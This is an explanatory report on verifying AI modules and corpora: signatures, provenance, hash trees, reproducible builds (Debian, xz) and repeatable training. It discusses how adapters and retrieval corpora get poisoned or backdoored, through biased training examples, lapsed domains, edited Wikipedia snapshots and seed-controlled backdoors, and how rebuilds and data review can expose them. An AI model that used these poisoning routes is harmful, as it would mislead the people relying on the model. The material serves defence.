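Some experienced maintainers think automated publishing is wrong for certain projects. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, rates publishing from one's own computer with strong two-factor login as the most secure option today, especially for critical packages with a few trusted maintainers. A person approves each release this way, but there is no independent record from a build service, and malware on the maintainer's computer could alter the package before approval. Staged publishing combines the two approaches and looks like the better compromise, as long as the maintainer examines the staged files before approving them.

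### The limit of both methods

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a particular identity or key approved files with particular hashes. A valid provenance attestation shows that a particular service or person stated that it made a file from particular inputs by a particular process. Both depend on the login provider, the build service and the owner's account being secure. Google (2025) likewise assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure when it argues for signing models.

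Neither method shows that the training data or documents were sound. Suppose the veterinarian overlooks the drug manufacturer's biased examples in the training set, trains the adapter on a level 3 service and signs it. The provenance contains the correct hash of the biased file and the signature is the veterinarian's own, so every check the clinic can run will succeed even though the adapter favours one company's drug.

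The records would become useful once somebody discovered the bias. Anyone could then search for other adapters whose provenance contained the same hash and warn their users. The search would find only adapters trained on an exact copy of the file, because removing a single line would change its hash.

### Signing a corpus that changes every day

An adapter may have a new version every few months, but a corpus of drug recalls and forum posts can change every day. Signing the corpus again after each change is not technically difficult. Suppose the clinic's supplier maintains 4,000 documents and changes 20 of them overnight. The supplier's software hashes the 20 changed documents, updates the manifest and signs it. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for all 4,000 documents take up 128 kilobytes.

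For a corpus of 21 million passages, like the largest in Qian's experiments, the hashes alone would take 672 megabytes. A hash tree avoids sending them all. The software hashes the passages, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The supplier signs only the root. To check one passage, the user needs one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree:

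log₂(21,000,000) ≈ 24.3, so 25 hashes, or 25 × 32 = 800 bytes

Changing a passage also means recomputing only about 25 hashes on the way up to the root.

The supplier should sign the collection as a whole as well as any individual documents. If each drug company signed its own leaflets, an intruder couldn't alter a leaflet but could remove a recall notice, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. A signed list of the entire corpus would expose the missing notice. The list also needs a version number and an expiry date, as in TUF, so that nobody can pass off last month's corpus as today's. The operator has to decide what happens when the list expires. For drug recalls, it may be safer to show the old documents with a clear warning than to show nothing.

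Tools for signing and provenance exist or are in development. *Sentry* (2025) covers both datasets and models and focuses on hashing very large files quickly. C2PA has a standard for signed records about photographs and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts that standard to training datasets and models.

If a program collects pages at midnight and signs them a minute later, the daily signature shows only that the program collected those pages. A false forum post from 11 p.m. is signed in the same way as a government recall notice. The supplier could have a person approve every change, which is manageable at 20 documents a day but not at 20,000.

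Sorting documents by source is more practical. The supplier can admit recall notices immediately if they carry the regulator's signature, hold edits to public wikis for a few days so that other editors can correct them, and send new forum posts to a reviewer or leave them out. The manifest should record each document's source and collection date as well as its hash. If a source later turns out to be unreliable, the supplier can remove everything from it and sign the corrected corpus the same day.

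## Reproducible builds, and whether weights and corpora can be rebuilt

A provenance attestation is somebody's statement of how they made a file, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. If the build is reproducible, other people can test the statement by rebuilding the file and comparing the results. Linux distributions have worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade, and nearly all of Debian, one of the largest, now builds reproducibly. Reproducing a module's training is harder, but for adapters the main obstacle is missing data, not cost.

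### Rebuilding a package

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file a computer runs. Most users install the binary. An intruder on the build server could add code to it that people reading the source would not see, as happened to the software company SolarWinds.

A build is reproducible, according to Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can make a copy that is identical bit for bit. For Debian, the check works like this:

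1. When Debian builds a package, it records the versions of the tools and libraries it used.
2. An independent rebuilder installs those versions on another computer and builds the package from the same source.
3. The rebuilder hashes the result and compares it with the hash of the package that Debian distributes.

If the hashes match, an intruder on Debian's build server did not add anything to that package, unless the rebuilder's computer made the same addition. A mismatch is less informative, because most mismatches have harmless causes, such as the time of the build or the name of a folder. Debian therefore has to remove these harmless differences before a mismatch can be a useful warning of tampering. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs of this kind.

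A user also shouldn't have to trust a single rebuilder. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, describes a tool that asks two independent rebuilders for signed confirmation before it installs a Debian package. An attacker would then have to compromise Debian's build server and both rebuilders in the same way.

### How much of Debian reproduces

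In May 2026, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary PC processors in forky, Debian's next release, and 98.3 percent of those that work on any processor. The figures for trixie, the current stable release, were 95.6 and 91.7 percent. A separate test by Reproducible Builds, which deliberately varies the build conditions to expose problems, gives 95.4 percent for forky on PC processors. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May, Debian's software has blocked new packages from the next release if they don't reproduce, as well as updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that never reproduced can stay for now, and maintainers can request an exception, as Gevers explained in a later message.

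A few missing packages can matter a lot to someone who wants to install only confirmed software, because the tool also requires every dependency to reproduce. If each package had a 97.2 percent chance independently, a program and its dependencies, 50 packages in all, would pass with probability

0.972⁵⁰ ≈ 0.24

The real chance is probably better, since many programs share the same well-tested dependencies.

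Debian's figures are unusual. A February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Of the images that could be built, only 2.7 percent were reproducible without changes to the build settings. PyPI has no defined way to do reproducible builds, according to *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026). Cannon thinks third parties could do the work without burdening package authors. Even without an exact match, recording the build tools would let users find every package built with a compromised tool.

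### What rebuilding would have caught in xz

xz is a compression program that most Linux systems include, and for years one unpaid volunteer ran the project. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, describe how a newcomer began contributing in 2021, while other accounts pressed the volunteer to work faster. The newcomer became a trusted co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. It let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in.

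Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor because logins on test systems had become about half a second slower. Freund (2024) reported on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that one part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, the packed copies of the source that a maintainer uploads for each version. Many distributions build from these archives. Freund added that builds made directly from the public repository did not get the backdoor.

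An ordinary rebuild would have missed this attack. The rebuilder would have started from the same archive as Debian, produced the same backdoored binary and correctly reported a match, since nobody had tampered with Debian's build. Checking the archive's signature would not have helped either, because the attacker was authorized to sign releases.

Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed a difference, but legitimate archives often differ too, because maintainers add manuals and generated configuration files so that users need fewer tools. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer's audit published by Optimized by Otto, shows that a later, clean xz archive contains dozens of files missing from the repository, one of them with more than 26,000 lines. The developer concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the attack.

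Debian says its debaudit service compares source packages with their original projects or their repositories. In January 2026, about 8 percent of the original source archives in Debian's development version could not be matched to the project's own archive, according to a message on a Debian mailing list (2026). Closing that gap would stop someone from altering an archive on its way into Debian. It would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the project's own archive was compromised.

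A more promising test is to build the program twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and compare the binaries. Extra manuals in the archive don't change the binary, but extra code does. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tried this on NixOS, another Linux distribution. With the backdoored release, the two binaries were identical because the backdoor was designed for Debian and Fedora and stayed inactive on NixOS. When Malka activated it, the binary from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The method therefore works if someone runs it on a system the attacker is targeting.

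Whether comparing the builds could expose the backdoor also depended on where the attacker put it. A trusted maintainer could have put all of it in the public repository, which already contained part of it. The two builds would then have matched, and only a person reading the code could have found the backdoor. A compromised compiler could also defeat the comparison by adding a backdoor to both binaries.

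### Why training twice gives different weights

For an adapter, the equivalent of source code is the training data, the training script and its settings, and the base model. A rebuilder would train the adapter again and compare hashes, but with ordinary training software they will almost never match.

One reason is deliberate randomness. Training starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order. A program can repeat both exactly if it starts from the same seed, the number it uses to generate all its random numbers.

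The harder problem is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds the 4s one at a time, it gets 1,004 each time, rounds it to 1,000, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

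A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits each sum among thousands of parallel units and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. The order affects the rounding errors, which are tiny but grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same base model and seed had the same measured error for two steps and different errors from the third step on. Such runs can produce meaningfully different models, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

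A rebuilder might accept an approximate match instead, but this would make poisoning easier to hide. In Lelle's experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, changing the random seed affected one statistic of the weights more than the poison did. A rebuilder who tolerated the differences between unpoisoned runs could easily have accepted a poisoned adapter too.

### What repeatable training costs

Programmers can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but then some units must wait for others. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic setting for attention, one of the main parts of a language model, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 percent. Its scheduling method makes the backward pass of attention, which works out how to change the weights during training, up to 1.28 times faster than the existing deterministic version. If both figures applied to the same computation, throughput would rise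 from 62 to about 79 percent of the normal rate.

Large developers already accept this tradeoff, partly because repeatable runs are easier to debug. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites DeepSeek-V4, whose makers built an end-to-end deterministic training system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction of large models a "tractable engineering problem". That seems right, although many of its examples concern running a finished model rather than training one. Running a model repeatably is also useful, because otherwise, when the clinic compares answers from an old and a new dose adapter, rounding differences unrelated to the adapter could change some of them.

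Rebuilding is also harder for outsiders who don't own the same chips as the author. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips, but only for one type of layer and only when running a model. *CertiSum* (2026) aims for identical results in training too, across platforms and different ways of dividing the work. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) does something similar for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. For now, the simplest solution is for the author to record the type and number of chips so that the rebuilder can rent the same ones.

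### An adapter compared with a base model

A common estimate for the number of calculations needed to train a whole model is

6 × weights × tokens

For an adapter the factor is closer to 4, because the software still runs every example through the base model but doesn't work out changes to the frozen weights. Suppose the veterinarian has 5,000 question-and-answer pairs of 400 tokens each and trains the adapter on them three times, for a total of 6 million tokens. The base model has 7 billion weights and, like FlexOlmo's public model, was trained on a trillion tokens. The table assumes a chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second.

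| | Dose adapter | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 6 million | 1 trillion |
| Calculations | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Time on one chip | 7 minutes | 3.3 years |
| Time if throughput is 37.9 percent lower | 11 minutes | 5.4 years |

Retraining the base model takes 250,000 times as much work. A large company could do it in about three weeks with 100 chips, but many current base models are larger and are trained on far more text. Few organisations would spend that much to check somebody else's model.

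Rebuilding the adapter takes 11 minutes on one chip and costs less than a few dollars. At that rate, a hub with 100 chips could rebuild all 36,000 adapters that Liu and colleagues found in their search in about three days. Many real adapters have more training data than this one, so the job might take several weeks, which a large hub could still afford. The rebuild would take the base model as given, much as Debian's rebuilders do with the compiler, so it would not reveal a backdoor in the base model.

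Converted and merged models are even better candidates for rebuilding. To check whether a quantized model is a faithful conversion, which a signature can't show, a rebuilder can convert the original again with the same software and compare hashes. Anyone with the original models and the merge coefficients can repeat a merge without training, though DARE also requires the random seed. An agent skill made only of text and readable scripts needs no rebuild because the folder is already the source.

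### When the data or the settings are missing

Nobody can rebuild an adapter without its training data, and authors may have good reasons to keep that data private. The veterinarian's questions may come from clients' letters, and a publisher may not be allowed to share its articles. FlexOlmo is designed to let data owners keep their text private, so outsiders can't rebuild its experts.

Even open projects can omit details needed to rebuild their models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used DataDecide, a collection of models from Ai2. The released files did not include the training settings, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from Ai2's old scripts, but they could compare the starting weights before training. A more recent project, OPEN-1B, which *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* cites, describes its training run as fully auditable.

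If the author will show the data to one trusted checker but not to the public, the checker can rebuild the module and publish the result. For a large model, the checker needs a method that takes less computation than a full rebuild. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for methods that let a trainer convince a checker that certain data produced certain weights. The trainer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The checker reruns the training for a few of those intervals and tests whether the results are close enough to the saved copies.

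A second test uses the fact that a model briefly does slightly better on examples it has just seen. If a saved copy shows no such improvement on the examples listed for that interval, the trainer probably didn't use them. The trainer must also commit to a random seed in advance, in a way the checker can verify. This makes it harder to plant the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described, where the attacker controls only the random numbers. In experiments, the methods caught all the attacks known from earlier research on proving that training took place.

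These tests are less suited to finding a small amount of poison. If the trainer tampered with one interval out of 100 and the checker repeats 10 at random, the chance of picking the tampered one is 10 percent. The second test can show that a listed example was missing, but to find an unlisted one the checker would have to guess what it was. Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples. With an adapter, the checker can avoid the sampling problem by repeating the entire training.

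Later work tries to avoid relying on approximate matches or disclosing the data. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer record certain rounding decisions so that a checker with a different chip could copy them. They reproduced the training of GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million weights, exactly on three types of GPU. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a trainer to prove that training was correct without revealing the data or weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, a thousand steps would take more than ten days, so the method was far too slow for an adapter on a model with billions of weights.

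### Rebuilding a corpus

A corpus needs no training, but its sources change. If the clinic's supplier collected drug recalls and forum posts on 1 March, someone rebuilding the corpus from the same pages in June will find different text. The supplier therefore has to keep a dated copy of every page it collected, with a hash for each. Wikipedia publishes dated copies of its articles, which a supplier can cite instead of making its own.

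Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) why the hashes are necessary. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. The researchers calculated that, for $60, they could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in either of two such collections. A hash recorded at collection would expose the replaced images, but it would also reject images that a website had merely resized. The researchers also found that an attacker could edit a Wikipedia page shortly before a snapshot, and the false text would stay in the snapshot even after editors corrected the live page.

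The next steps turn the pages into a searchable corpus. Removing menus and cutting the text into passages is ordinary text processing, and a rebuilder who runs the same program version on the files in the same order should get identical passages. A keyword search index consists mostly of word counts, so it is also easy to reproduce.

Embeddings are harder to reproduce exactly because a model computes them, and rounding can vary with the chip and with how many passages the model processes at once. These rounding errors don't grow as they do in training, since each passage goes through the model only once. Someone rebuilding the embeddings can reasonably accept differences in the last few digits, or the supplier can publish the embeddings and their hashes so that every user searches the same numbers.

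Large collections often use an approximate index, which finds good matches quickly without comparing the question with every passage. Its structure can depend on random choices and on the order in which parallel processes add passages, so two indexes of the same text may return different documents. The supplier can fix the random seed and the order, though this slows indexing. The clinic doesn't need an approximate index for its 4,000 documents. With 768 numbers per embedding, comparing a question with all of them takes about 3 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a few thousandths of a second.

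Rebuilding a corpus from its snapshot would reveal a document that the supplier had secretly added, or a recall notice that had gone missing, between the snapshot and the index. To check the snapshot itself, the rebuilder needs a copy of the same pages that someone else made around the same date.

### When the source itself is poisoned

The main objection is that a perfect rebuild from poisoned data reproduces the poison. If the drug manufacturer's examples are in the veterinarian's training set, everyone who rebuilds the adapter will get the same biased adapter with the same hash. Levsen makes the equivalent point about packages, that a reproducible build of insecure software is still insecure.

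The objection is correct, but data is much easier to examine than weights. A clinic that suspects an adapter starts with 42 million numbers that nobody can read. If a rebuild succeeds, the clinic knows that the adapter came from these 5,000 questions and answers, this script and this base model. Editing the weights directly, or training on extra examples and leaving them out of the published set, would have produced a different hash, so an attacker has to put the poison where people can look for it.

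A vet could read the 5,000 training examples, which contain about 1.5 million words, in 100 hours. Searching them for each manufacturer's name would take minutes and might show that one company's drug appears far more often than its competitors'. The clinic could then remove the suspect examples, retrain the adapter in 11 minutes and ask both versions the same questions. If the preference for that drug disappears, and does so again with other random seeds, the clinic has found the cause and has a repaired adapter. No method for repairing a backdoored adapter from its weights works nearly as well.

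Published training data would also help defend against hidden triggers. Kaneko's defender could learn a trigger rule only from labelled examples of it, which a buyer normally lacks. A complete training set contains the examples that taught the model the rule, although nobody has marked which ones they are.

Some poisoned content would pass a careful reading, just as most of the well-written false documents got past Qian's annotators. Part of the xz backdoor was in the public repository for weeks without anyone recognising it. A reviewer is therefore much more likely to catch a crude trigger phrase than a set of plausible sentences that are slightly too favourable to one drug.

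Size is the other limit. At the same reading speed, one person would need about 5,700 years without a break to read the trillion tokens behind the base model, so its developers have to rely on automatic filters and samples. If one document in a million were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would probably miss them all. But anyone who later finds a suspicious phrase can search the whole dataset for it and find out where it came from.
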